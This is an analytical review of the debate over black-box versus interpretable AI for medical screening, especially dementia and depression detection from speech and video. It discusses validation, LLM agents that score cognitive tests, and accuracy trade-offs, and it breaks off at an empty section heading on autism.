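In 2019, Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known argument for trusting black-box models in medicine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable and found that London had become a figurehead for those who say it need not be.

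London argues that careful tests of whether something works are often more reliable than explanations of why it should. People expect experts to be able to explain their advice. Structural engineers can do this because they understand very well what makes a bridge stand up, but doctors often can't. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for decades without being sure why it works. Theories have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

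If so, doctors should judge a diagnostic tool mainly by its accuracy compared with the alternatives. Choosing a less accurate tool because it is readable would mean more missed cases or more unnecessary follow-up tests. London also doubts that reading a model gives people the understanding they want. The nine-item clock score, for example, is easy to read but doesn't explain how memory loss affects drawing.

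Both sides cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Critics of black boxes say this shows why doctors need to be able to read a model, since a doctor who trusted the ranking might send these patients home. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care.

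That answer makes testing more demanding, because testers would have to try a tool on the decision it will inform, as London asks. Developers should specify the tool's task, test it on several datasets and compare it with standard care in trials that follow new patients. They should then keep auditing it in use.

Many accuracy studies do not meet the standard that the comparison with drugs implies. A drug trial can measure whether patients get better, but an accuracy study of a screening tool measures only whether its labels match a diagnosis. This is more like showing that a drug lowers cholesterol than showing that it prevents heart attacks.

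### Validation in place of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach a similar conclusion by criticising post-hoc explanations. Their main example is a heat map, which colours the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced a network's decision. A doctor who sees a bright patch over the lung can't tell whether the network responded to a sign of pneumonia, the edge of the heart or a texture from the scanner. People tend to assume it used the feature they would have used. Similarly, highlighting the word "thing" in a dementia transcript would not show what the network had learned to associate with it.

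An explanation of how a network reached its answer can itself be wrong, so it adds another source of error. Even a correct explanation wouldn't show that the answer was justified. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore think that explanations of individual decisions give clinicians false reassurance.

Ghassemi and colleagues would rather have developers test a tool on as many different populations as possible, and show that it improves patients' health without disproportionately harming marginalised groups. Doctors trust acetaminophen (paracetamol) because of many randomised trials, although its mechanism is still only partly understood. Ghassemi and colleagues also cite an investigation of racial bias in a healthcare algorithm. The investigators found the bias by comparing inputs, outputs and patients' outcomes across many people. Even fully understanding the algorithm did not reveal it, because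 the fault lay in how the designers had framed the problem.

They still want developers and auditors to use explanations to look for faults. Heat maps once showed that a skin-cancer model was focusing on surgeons' pen marks.

Rudin agrees with much of this criticism but takes it as a reason to prefer readable models over better-tested black boxes. The choice depends on whether a readable model of similar accuracy exists for the task.

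### Clinicians' own judgement

Clinical judgement is often hard to inspect too. London notes that doctors routinely adjust for a patient's age and other illnesses in ways that go beyond the trial evidence, and it may be unclear what they are relying on. Martin, Rouas and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Comparison With Artificial Intelligence Shed Light*, say that clinicians can be seen as a "non-explicit black-box model", and compare psychiatrists' reasoning with machine learning step by step. Psychiatrists learn from many cases, with exams that reward or penalise their answers, much as a classifier learns from labelled examples. Their decisions also depend on their willingness to take risks and on how many patients they have to see that day.

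This is a good answer to anyone who would reject a tool merely for being opaque, but clinicians can do things that a classifier can't. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* (2020) notes that a patient can at least question a doctor about a decision, although people easily rationalise their decisions afterwards. Martin and colleagues add that a psychiatrist who hears about a sleep problem will ask what kind it is, while a model has only the data that its designers chose. Unlike a network that receives only the recording, a doctor who learns that a patient has always stammered can disregard the slow speech.

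Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, use the same comparison to defend post-hoc explanations. Human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements, and we rely on those explanations anyway. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that they are arguing against a prevailing mood they describe as deeply pessimistic about such explanations.

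### Recent defences of testing

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defends computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true outputs. Nobody has to trace the calculation, but Durán requires more evidence of reliability than a high score, including sound scientific practice and scrutiny by other experts.

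Durán's example is a 2016 neural network that sorted about 1,850 identity photos into criminals and non-criminals, with an AUC of 0.954. When its creators retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had done more than memorise the photos. Durán still argues that they had no justification for calling someone a criminal because of their face. Speech tools for dementia have a stronger scientific basis, because dementia affects speech. But a test score alone doesn't show that a particular network is responding to those effects, so on Durán's view its developers would need further evidence.

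Blackman and Veerapen accept black boxes when a clinician makes the final decision, but not when the software decides alone. They compare an unexplained output to a clinical guideline. About half of guideline recommendations are based on expert opinion alone, and doctors weigh them against everything else they know about the patient.

Blackman and Veerapen also offer a mathematical argument. Let $F$ be all the algorithms that could do a task, $E$ the explainable ones, and $A(f)$ the accuracy of algorithm $f$. Since every member of $E$ is also in $F$,

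$$\max_{f \in E} A(f) \le \max_{f \in F} A(f)$$

Requiring explainability narrows the choice of algorithms, so it can never raise the best achievable accuracy and may lower it. This is of little help in judging a real tool, because nobody can search every possible algorithm, and with 166 training cases, a wider search makes it easier to find one that fits those people by luck. Blackman and Veerapen themselves accept that a particular explainable model may outperform a particular black box.

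### Patients unlike those in the test

Critics reply that a test covers only the kinds of people and places included in it. One paper in Blackman and Veerapen's review describes a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the images unusable. The paper argues that drug trials transfer to new settings more easily than software trials do.

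Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in the training data, as with a drug trial. This helps only if the developer records the traits that matter and publishes them. A doctor might find the participants' ages but not their accents or the microphones they used.

The critics are right that evidence from one group may not apply to another, but interpretable tools can have the same problem, as DCTclock's much weaker results in India suggest.

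A bigger difficulty for London's position is that developers rarely do the necessary tests. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4% of machine-learning studies in high-impact medical informatics journals include external validation, which means testing a model on data from elsewhere. London's argument can't justify using a black box that nobody has tested in this way.

### A result that patients cannot dispute

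Someone flagged by the nine-item clock score can dispute a specific step, such as a digit the software misread, which someone flagged by a network cannot do. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts that opacity is not unusual in medicine as far as health outcomes are concerned, but objects that it denies patients answers to important questions about their care.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that patients need to know a procedure's risks and benefits to consent, and have never needed to know its mechanism. If a clinician makes the decision, the patient can ask the clinician for reasons. This is a fairly good reply for people whom a screening test flags, because the next step is further testing, which will usually settle whether they have the condition better than an argument about the score would.

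The case for proof by testing is less convincing for people whom the screening wrongly clears. They may get no further tests, and a relative who suspects a mistake can't check the network's reasoning. With a word-recall test, the relative could find that the software had given credit for a word the patient never said.

The objection also has force when a memory clinic uses a score to decide who gets a scarce appointment. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) argues that fairness requires explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. An accurate ranking may produce good results overall, but a patient near the bottom can reasonably ask why others came first.

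Leaving the decision to a clinician doesn't remove the problem if the clinician can't evaluate the network's answer. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is well and the network classifies the patient as ill. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) considers the suggestion that the doctor should defer to whichever of them is more reliable. Often nobody knows which is more reliable, and the answer may differ between the general population, the local community and patients with a particular disease.

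### Software that changes after the test

A drug trial tests a fixed compound, but developers can update software at any time. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters the same information for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. Two hospitals that update their copies separately can also get different answers for the same patient. New training data can reduce a model's accuracy, and even changing the order of the data can produce a substantially different model. Doctors who have learned when to trust the old version may make more mistakes until they adjust to the new one.

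Developers can avoid some of this by freezing the version in use and retesting every update. But the inputs will still change, because hospitals change their equipment and record systems and the mix of patients shifts. The critics are therefore right that one successful trial can't justify using a tool indefinitely, as it might for a drug. But they haven't shown that testing is the wrong way to justify trust, and London already asks for regular audits.

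Learned representations make updates harder in one respect, because a classifier's weights fit a particular version of an encoder. If a developer switches encoders, the 1,024 numbers no longer mean the same thing, and the developer must retrain and retest the classifier. The number of animals a person named means the same thing whichever speech recogniser produced the transcript, and clinic staff can check a new recogniser by counting the animals in a few answers themselves.

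## The case for combining them: language models that score standard tests

Clinic staff can check how many animals a patient named, whichever software produced the transcript, and several research groups have built screening tools that use scores staff can check this way. A language model converts the patient's words into named scores, and a fixed rule converts the scores into a result. Nobody can follow how the language model arrives at a score, but a clinician can compare the score with the transcript and apply the rule by hand.

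If simple models do about as well as complex ones on meaningful features, as Rudin argues, a neural network could produce the features and a simple rule could make the decision. For this to work, the network has to score answers about as well as a trained person, and the rule has to identify patients about as well as a black box would. Kang and colleagues tested both requirements with Agentic Cognitive Profiling, the system that counted the twelve Cantonese animals.

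### How the system scores an answer

The system consists of several agents, each of which is a language model with instructions for one job. They all run on Qwen3-8B, a model small enough for the researchers to host themselves. Six of the eight tasks come from the spoken part of the MoCA, and the other two are the delayed recalls of a word list. Scoring takes five steps:

1. The system sends the transcript of each answer to an examiner agent for that task.
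2. The examiner picks out the relevant words, following written guidelines and worked examples. For animal naming, it ignores false starts, recognises colloquial Cantonese names and merges duplicates.
3. The examiner passes the words to a fixed function, which counts them or checks them against a list.
4. A verifier agent compares the examiner's output with the transcript. If it finds an error, it describes the error and the examiner tries again, up to three times. After that the system accepts the result even if the verifier still rejects it.
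5. The system adds up the scores and compares them with norms for the person's age and education. Either fixed clinical cutoffs or a trained classifier then makes the decision.

The third step matters most to Kang and colleagues because language models can miscount, while a counting function always gives the same total for the same list. So the examiner decides which words count as animals, and the function counts them. In some tasks, the examiner has almost nothing to interpret. When the patient has to repeat a sentence, the examiner only passes the target sentence and the transcript to a function that looks for keywords.

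The recordings came from 1,063 Cantonese speakers aged 60 or over, who each spent about an hour and a half doing tests with a clinician. The researchers used the 402 sessions that people had transcribed by hand and divided into tasks. Professional assessors had labelled each person as healthy or at risk of Alzheimer's disease. For training, the researchers used 334 of the sessions, and they kept the other 68 for testing.

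Since the agents worked from clean transcripts, the study can't show how speech-recognition errors would affect the scores. *MemoCare* (2026) describes a phone app that does face this problem, because it applies separate scoring rules to text from Google's speech recogniser. For some tasks, the rules look only for relevant words and ignore negations and corrections, because the transcript may be incomplete. A patient who says "it isn't March" could get credit for saying March.

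### How often the scores matched

The table gives the percentage of test participants whose automated score exactly matched the human one. For the last two columns, the researchers removed the verifier or made the language model do its own counting.

| Task (maximum score) | Full system | No verifier | No counting functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture naming (3) | 97.0 | 97.0 | 92.6 |
| Repeating digits (2) | 98.5 | 98.5 | 77.3 |
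| Subtracting sevens (3) | 82.4 | 70.6 | 63.2 |
| Repeating sentences (2) | 89.7 | 89.7 | 86.8 |
| Animal naming (1) | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.5 |
| What two things have in common (2) | 82.3 | 64.7 | 67.6 |
| Word recall after 10 minutes (16) | 94.1 | 94.1 | 27.9 |
| Word recall after 30 minutes (16) | 92.6 | 92.6 | 23.5 |

Kang and colleagues report an accuracy of 90.5% for the full system. This is an average over the six MoCA tasks, weighted by each task's points, and excludes the two recall trials, where the system did slightly better.

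The counting functions made the biggest difference on word recall. Without them, the model's total for the ten-minute trial was off by more than two words on average. Scoring of animal naming didn't get worse without them, because people earn a single point on that task for reaching a threshold. Even the full system miscounted by about half an animal on average, but this rarely changed whether someone earned the point.

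The verifier helped mainly with subtraction and questions about what two things have in common. Most of the benefit came from the first retry. A larger model might need less correction, as Kang and colleagues expect. Some of the remaining mismatches may not be system errors, since human assessors and transcribers often disagreed about whether a patient had pronounced a repeated sentence correctly.

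### Mistakes that the verifier missed

One patient who was subtracting sevens from 100 hesitated a lot but gave 93, 84, 81, 64 and 57. The examiner listed 93, 84, 76, 69 and 62. The verifier flagged the last three because nobody had said them. The examiner then returned 93, 84, 79, 72 and 65, and the verifier flagged the last three again. Finally, the examiner returned only 93 and 84, and the verifier passed the result.

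The final list contains no invented answers, but it omits three that the patient really gave. The omission probably lowers the patient's score, because the usual MoCA instructions give credit for each correct subtraction, even if the previous answer was wrong. Under that rule, 57 is correct because it is seven less than 64, so the patient has two correct answers and earns two points. Scored from the shortened list, the patient would get only one.

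The verifier can also overrule a correct score. When asked what a train and a bicycle have in common, a patient answered that both use wheels to move. The examiner accepted this, as the human assessor had, but the verifier rejected it for describing a feature instead of naming a category such as transport. In another case, the examiner wrongly rejected the answer that a watch and a ruler both measure things, and the verifier corrected the score.

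The verifier also missed the bear that the examiner had wrongly added to the Cantonese speaker's list of animals. The examiner may have copied it from the worked example in its instructions, which includes a bear. The verifier runs on the same language model as the examiner, so it may well miss some of the same errors.

Anyone who checks the transcripts can find these mistakes. But a busy clinic would probably check only surprising results, and it is not surprising when an older patient loses a point on subtraction.

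### Whether readable scores cost accuracy

Kang and colleagues conclude that "construct validity and predictive performance need not be traded off". Their best version fed the agents' scores into a support vector machine and classified 85.3% of the test group correctly. The best baseline used the same type of classifier with BERT, a neural network that turns text into a learned representation, and reached 79.4%.

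The paper gives percentages but not counts. The counts in the next table are reconstructed from those percentages, which fit a test group of 25 patients and 43 healthy people. The percentages are averages over five runs, so the counts describe a typical run.

| System | Correct (of 68) | Patients found (of 25) | False alarms (of 43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' scores, trained classifier | 58 | 18 | 3 |
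| Agents' scores, fixed clinical cutoffs | 56 | 18 | 5 |
| BERT, trained classifier | 54 | 18 | 7 |
| 13 simple language features, trained classifier | 48 | 21 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B deciding directly from transcripts | 48 | 20 | 15 |

The best version and BERT each found 18 of the 25 patients, though not necessarily the same 18. The whole gain of 5.9 percentage points comes from four fewer false alarms.

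Four people are too few to show that one system is better. The relevant evidence is the people on whom one system was right and the other wrong. If the two were equally good, each of these people would be as likely to favour one as the other. The case most favourable to the new system is that there were only four disagreements and it was right every time. The exact paired test (McNemar's test) then gives

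$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125$$

Two equally good systems would produce such a one-sided split about one time in eight. The evidence would be weaker still if there were more disagreements, with some going each way. For example, with five in favour of the new system and one against, $p$ is about 0.22.

The comparison also favoured the new system for reasons unrelated to readability. Kang and colleagues didn't fine-tune BERT (adjust the network itself to the task) because early experiments had shown no consistent improvement. They also had to translate the Cantonese transcripts into Simplified Chinese for it. BERT received only the text, whereas the new system's inputs included recall scores adjusted for age and education. Averaging BERT's numbers also seems a poor way to preserve exactly how many words someone recalled.

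The study found no loss of accuracy from using readable scores, but it was too small to rule one out, and a stronger baseline might have done better.

The fixed cutoffs are a readable decision rule and needed no training cases, yet they found as many patients as the support vector machine, with two more false alarms. They also did far better than the same language model did when it made the decision itself from the transcripts, the patient's age and education, and a guide to the tests.

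The published recall (another name for sensitivity) for the fixed cutoffs is higher, at 80.2%, but no whole number of patients out of 25 gives that figure. It fits if it averages the 72% of patients and the 88% of healthy people whom the cutoffs classified correctly. The other main rows appear to report results for patients alone. Kang and colleagues report the highest F1, a measure that combines recall with positive predictive value, for the fixed cutoffs. Calculated for patients alone, the cutoffs' F1 would be about 75%, compared with 78.3% for the support vector machine and 72.0% for BERT.

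A smaller problem is that the researchers seem to have used the test group to choose how to estimate the norms for the shortened MoCA. They tried three methods and chose one partly because it screened best, and the results they used for this choice match the final test results. The effect can't have been large, because the chosen method reached 82.4% accuracy and the other two reached 81.8%.

### What bad counting did to the decision

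Kang and colleagues also measured screening accuracy without the counting functions, when the model got most word-recall totals wrong. With the fixed cutoffs, the number of patients found fell from 18 to 10, judging by the same kind of reconstruction. With the support vector machine, it rose from 18 to 19, and correct classifications overall fell from 58 to 56 out of 68, still two more than BERT.

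A likely explanation is that the model's mistakes followed a pattern. If it usually counts two words too many, many patients who should fail the test will pass under a fixed cutoff. A classifier trained on the same inflated counts can learn a cutoff two words higher and still separate the groups.

This makes the trained classifier more robust, but its accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the scores are right. A clinician might see "recalled six words" beside a correct result when the patient had recalled four. The fixed cutoffs fail more visibly when the measurements are wrong.

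Removing the verifier had the opposite effect. The support vector machine then found only 12 of the 25 patients, although the word-recall scores hadn't changed. The invented answers may have caused the drop, since a patient credited with subtractions that nobody performed looks healthier. With 25 patients, chance could also explain part of it.

### Scores that depend on judgement

A transcript shows clearly whether a patient recalled the word "velvet". Other groups have used language models to assign scores that require more interpretation, and their results have been less consistent.

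In *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks*, Kleiman (2026) gave five language models descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture, in which a boy on a tipping stool takes cookies while a sink overflows. The models answered 22 yes-or-no questions about each description, with fairly definite answers, such as whether the speaker had mentioned the boy standing on the stool. Three human raters answered the same questions for all 25 speakers, and on average each differed from the agreed answers on 1.2 of the 22 questions. None of the models did significantly worse, though small differences would be hard to detect with 25 speakers.

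Kleiman also reports that the models were much more consistent than the people. Agreement across three runs of a model was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.35 among the three people. But running one model three times is like asking one person to score the same description three times, so a systematic mistake will recur. Llama 3, for example, made five mistakes on the question about the overflowing sink in every run.

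An earlier test was less encouraging. In *Automated Scoring of Narrative Recall Assessments Using Large Language Models*, Kleiman, Rader and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score how well 28 people retold a short story. Its scores correlated with human raters' scores at about 0.65, even though the model worked from hand-corrected transcripts.

In *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description*, Xu, Kadambi and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate Cookie Theft descriptions from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe) on seven qualities, including whether the speaker covered the important parts of the picture and described events in a logical order. They then trained XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, to detect dementia from the seven ratings.

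Accuracy depended heavily on which language model did the rating. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, it was 85% on a public test set of 48 people. With two smaller models, it was 58% and 63%, not far above guessing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that even the best figure is below what earlier studies achieved with BERT, which counts against any general claim that scores can be made readable without losing accuracy.

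Eight speech-language pathologists who reviewed Claude's ratings of ten descriptions mostly agreed with them but had some objections. They found that Claude treated informal speech such as "outta" and "hafta" as a sign of impairment, and that it was too severe on people who didn't describe what the characters were thinking, which the instructions don't ask for. Healthy speakers averaged about 1.5 out of 3 on the item about characters' thoughts.

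A named score can even refer to something the model has no good way to observe. *Reading between the Lines* (2026) describes language models that rate 20 features of clinical interviews from 0 to 1 to assess dementia and depression. It includes the question "How fast is the speech rate?", which is hard to answer from a plain written transcript. Software could calculate the rate from the word timings, and anyone could check the result.

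Chlasta, Struzik and Wójcik (2025), in *Enhancing dementia and cognitive decline detection with large language models*, asked GPT-4o to rate the number of valid words in a word-naming task from 0 to 10, although a simple count would have been enough. Their paper describes 10 as heavy dementia in one place and as the best score in another. They fed the ratings and HuBERT's learned representations into a neural network that distinguished healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment or dementia. Its F1 score was 55.2% on 40 people, against 55.0% for the best baseline. The design therefore gave up the readable decision that the other systems were built to provide, with little improvement over the baseline.

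### A readable decision on untested inputs

*DiAbot* (Alshamlan, 2026) applies the division of labour to the Clinical Dementia Rating, an interview that clinicians use to judge how severe a person's dementia is. GPT-4o interviews the patient and rates six areas, such as memory and personal care. A decision tree then combines the ratings into an overall stage, and the patient can see the ratings before submitting them.

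Alshamlan trained the tree on clinicians' six ratings and the stages that the official scale's published rule derives from them. The tree's accuracy of 99.86% therefore shows only how well it reproduces that rule, as Alshamlan stresses. This accuracy implies about six errors in a test set of nearly 4,000 records, which a program containing the official rule wouldn't make. Alshamlan didn't compare the tree with such a program.

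The interview is the uncertain part. Alshamlan scripted 80 conversations, and GPT-4o's six ratings all matched her own in 76 of them. Nobody has yet tested whether the whole system reaches the right stage with real patients. DiAbot also questions only the patient, whereas the official interview includes someone who knows the patient well, because people with dementia tend to underreport their difficulties.

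*HiMA-MDD* (2026) applies the same arrangement to depression. Its agents use a clinical interview to rate eight symptoms, including low mood, poor sleep and fatigue, from 0 to 3 each, following a standard questionnaire called the PHQ-8. The system adds up the points and places anyone with 10 or more in the depressed range. This scoring rule is transparent, but the difficulty lies in getting the eight ratings right.

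### What changes when a different model does the rating

Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, tested how much those ratings depend on the software. He combined 11 open language models with five wordings of the request and several ways of presenting the interview and calculating the score, which made 880 automated raters. Each rated the same 189 interviews on the PHQ-8 scale, and Lin compared their scores with the questionnaires the participants had filled in themselves.

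When the raters summed the eight symptoms, the choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variation in the totals, and stable differences between the participants accounted for 10.5%. Every participant got a positive result from some raters and a negative one from others.

Even among the 540 raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, two chosen at random disagreed on 40% of participants on average. AUC ignores the cutoff, so adding three points to everyone's total leaves a rater's AUC unchanged but makes it flag many more people. Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had almost identical AUCs of about 0.80 in typical use. Out of 100 people, 30 of whom would screen positive on the questionnaire, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one.

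Trivial changes to the setup also had large effects. Some raters chose from the letters A to D, with A meaning "not at all". Reversing the letters so that A meant "nearly every day" typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points. Running a compressed copy of one model on different software changed about a fifth of its decisions.

Most raters also gave eight ratings that were consistent with each other, but across the 880 raters, internal consistency had practically no relationship with AUC. Lin suggests that a model can rate all eight symptoms from one overall impression of a person, whether or not that impression is right.

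Lin's findings don't transfer directly to word recall. An interview may never mention appetite, so a model has to guess, whereas the transcript of a recall test contains every word the person recalled. The questionnaire is also an imperfect standard, because people may describe themselves differently on a form and in conversation. Lin tested only open models. The larger ones ranked people better but were no better at putting the right number of people above the cutoff.

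A clinic can fix part of the problem with its own data. When Lin used 40 participants with known questionnaire scores to reset each rater's cutoff, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75% and disagreement fell from 40% to 20%. Lin found similar results in 86 new interviews. But a correction from one set of interviews didn't always work on another. After Lin corrected scores in the second set by subtracting each rater's average error in the first, the raters flagged a median of 23% of people, while 34% screened positive on the questionnaire. A clinic that switches to a new language model, or changes how it records interviews, would need to check the cutoff again, even though the rule "10 or more" stays the same.

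## Whether readable models are less accurate

If a readable model were as accurate as a black box, clinicians would have little reason to accept the black box. People who argue about this often mean different things by "readable", because a developer can restrict a model in at least three ways:

- in form, for example by requiring a points score instead of 500 decision trees
- in the number of features, so that the whole score fits on a page
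- in the kind of feature, for example by allowing only what a clinician could observe.

Each restriction can cost accuracy separately. The gap between an unrestricted tool and a readable one splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{raw}} - A_{\text{readable}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{raw}} - A_{\text{named}})}_{\text{cost of the inputs}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{named}} - A_{\text{readable}})}_{\text{cost of the form}}$$

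Here $A_{\text{raw}}$ is the best accuracy any model can reach on new patients from the full recording. $A_{\text{named}}$ is the best any model, however complex, can reach on new patients from named features, and $A_{\text{readable}}$ is the best a short readable model can reach from the same features.

Rudin's claim that accuracy and readability rarely conflict is about the accuracy lost by using a readable type of model. Defenders of learned representations mostly worry about the accuracy lost by limiting the inputs to readable features, so both sides could be right. Both losses also vary. In the clock-drawing study, switching to a points score lowered the AUC by 0.05 with the simplest features and by 0.10 with the richest.

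### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin and her colleagues have a theory of why the form often costs so little. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, start from the fact that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. They call these models the Rashomon set, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Formally,

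$$R(\theta) = \{ f \in F : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

$F$ contains every model under consideration, $\hat{L}(f)$ is the share of training cases that model $f$ gets wrong, and $\hat{f}$ is the model with the fewest errors. If $\theta$ is 0.01, the set contains every model whose training error is within one percentage point of the best model's.

The larger the set of good models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 models are good. A random draw of 526 models then has a better than 99% chance of including at least one good model. Simple models aren't a random draw, as the three researchers acknowledge, but they are often spread widely enough among complex models for one to come close to the best.

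Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why the set tends to be large for medical data. By noise they mean that the features don't fully determine the label. Two people can recall the same number of words when only one of them has dementia. The argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. If a model is wrong about 10% of people and chance then flips 20% of the labels, its measured error rate rises to 26%. The variance of the error on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
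2. Results on the training data therefore become a worse guide to results on new people, especially for complex models, which can fit the noise.
3. An analyst who checks the models on held-out data notices this and switches to a simpler type, such as a shallower decision tree.
4. Among simpler models, a larger share are nearly as good as the best, so an even simpler one may do just as well.

Noise also narrows the measured differences between models. In the same example, a second model that was wrong about 15% of people would have a measured error rate of 29%, so the gap between the two models would shrink from five percentage points to three.

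When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell. Across 19 datasets, the share of good models shrank as the researchers allowed more complex models. They say the link between noise and the number of good models rests mostly on experiments like these, because they don't yet have tight mathematical bounds.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that the argument holds even if a complex process produced the data, since the analyst must still simplify to avoid fitting noise. So the theory predicts that simple and complex models will be equally accurate only for a given amount of data. With far more patients, noise would do less harm, and a complex model might be more accurate.

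A more serious limit is that this theory compares simple and complex models that receive the same inputs. It can explain why choosing a simple model loses little accuracy, but it can't show that the same is true of restricting the inputs to a set of features, which may leave out useful signs.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts a similar boundary. She separates noisy problems from those where the input determines the answer, such as whether a photo contains a chair. Neural networks dominate in vision and language, where she thinks most problems are not noisy. Screening from speech doesn't fit neatly into either group. Its input is raw sound, which neural networks handle well, but a minute of speech leaves the diagnosis uncertain.

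Among simple models, Rudin prefers carefully optimised decision trees and points scores, or generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. Such a curve can show risk levelling off with age. Plain logistic regression is often too simple, because it changes the score by the same amount for every extra year of age.

### Benchmarks on named features

Studies of tabular data, in which each person is a row of named quantities, mostly support Rudin's view that a readable form need not make a model less accurate. In 2019, Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine-learning methods for clinical prediction. They found no average difference in AUC in the comparisons with a low risk of bias, and an advantage for machine learning only in those with a high risk.

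In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on a much larger scale, using survey answers to predict which of 442,067 Americans had reported ever having a heart attack. The readable model was an explainable boosting machine, a generalised additive model that can also include curves for pairs of features. With 37 features, its AUC was 0.843, compared with 0.844 for the best black box and 0.841 for plain logistic regression.

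The researchers had decided in advance that a difference in AUC of less than 0.005 would not matter, and the readable model stayed within that margin of every other model. Restricting the inputs to the 15 features that people could report without a clinician's involvement had a much larger effect. It lowered the readable model's AUC by about 0.02, and the black-box models' AUCs by about as much.

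This model is harder to read than the nine-item clock score. A clinician can inspect each of its curves, but would struggle to add up dozens of them by hand.

Some readable models do badly on certain datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several methods on seven datasets using F1. On one, logistic regression scored 0.476 and a decision tree 0.844, while XGBoost, a black box, scored 0.942. On another, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. How far a readable model falls behind a black box therefore depends on both the problem and the readable model used.

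Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, show how hard it is to choose the best readable model in advance. They ran 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, 79 of which involved sorting cases into two classes. No method was consistently best at two-class sorting, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which method would do best. They tested no black-box models, so their benchmark can't measure the accuracy gap between readable and black-box models. Their results do suggest that a study with only one readable method may underestimate how accurate readable models can be.

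### Depression from faces

In screening from video or speech, researchers more often compare kinds of input than forms of model. Bilalpur, Hinduja and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, compared named facial features with learned ones for detecting depression. They used two very different sets of recordings:

- 148 mothers, 73 of them depressed, each spent about 15 minutes trying to resolve a disagreement with their child.
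- 50 patients in treatment for depression had 135 interviews with clinicians. They were still depressed at 81 of these interviews and had improved by the other 54.

The named features were 293 statistics about face and head movement, such as how often a facial muscle was active and how fast the head turned. A support vector machine combined them. The learned features came from a network pretrained on nine million face images, and a small neural network classified them.

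| Measure | Recordings | Named features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | Interviews | 0.634 | 0.583 |
| Balanced accuracy | Mothers | 0.623 | 0.597 |
| Fairness by race | Interviews | 0.682 | 0.541 |
| Fairness by race | Mothers | 0.721 | 0.727 |
| Fairness by sex | Interviews | 0.802 | 0.741 |
| Balanced accuracy after transfer | Trained on mothers, tested on interviews | 0.500 | 0.452 |
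| Balanced accuracy after transfer | Trained on interviews, tested on mothers | 0.505 | 0.477 |

The fairness measure compares two groups, such as men and women. It takes the share of each group's depressed people whom the model flags and divides the smaller share by the larger. It does the same for people who aren't depressed, and the lower of the two ratios is the result. A value of 1 means the model flags depressed people at the same rate in both groups, and likewise people who aren't depressed.

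The named features were more accurate in both settings, but the difference was statistically significant only for the interviews. They were also fairer in the interviews, while the two approaches were about equally fair for the mothers. The paper's conclusion has these two settings the wrong way round. When the researchers trained each approach in one setting and tested it in the other, neither did meaningfully better than guessing, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

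The 156 facial-muscle statistics did slightly better on transfer when used alone, scoring 0.536 and 0.544. They were also the fairest option in the interviews, scoring 0.873 for race and 0.979 for sex.

These results are weaker evidence for named features than they seem. The fairness figures for race in the interviews are based on seven non-white patients. The researchers tested significance as if the 135 interviews were independent, but each patient contributed nearly three on average, so the test probably overstates the evidence. They also averaged the learned features over each utterance, while the named features included speeds and accelerations. Chen and colleagues, who didn't average the learned features, mostly found that they performed better than named features on video.

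The study also provides little evidence about readable decisions. Nobody could follow how a support vector machine with 293 inputs reaches its decisions, so Bilalpur and colleagues measured only the effect of changing the inputs. Even the best result, 0.634, is far below what a clinic would need.

### Autism from clinical notes

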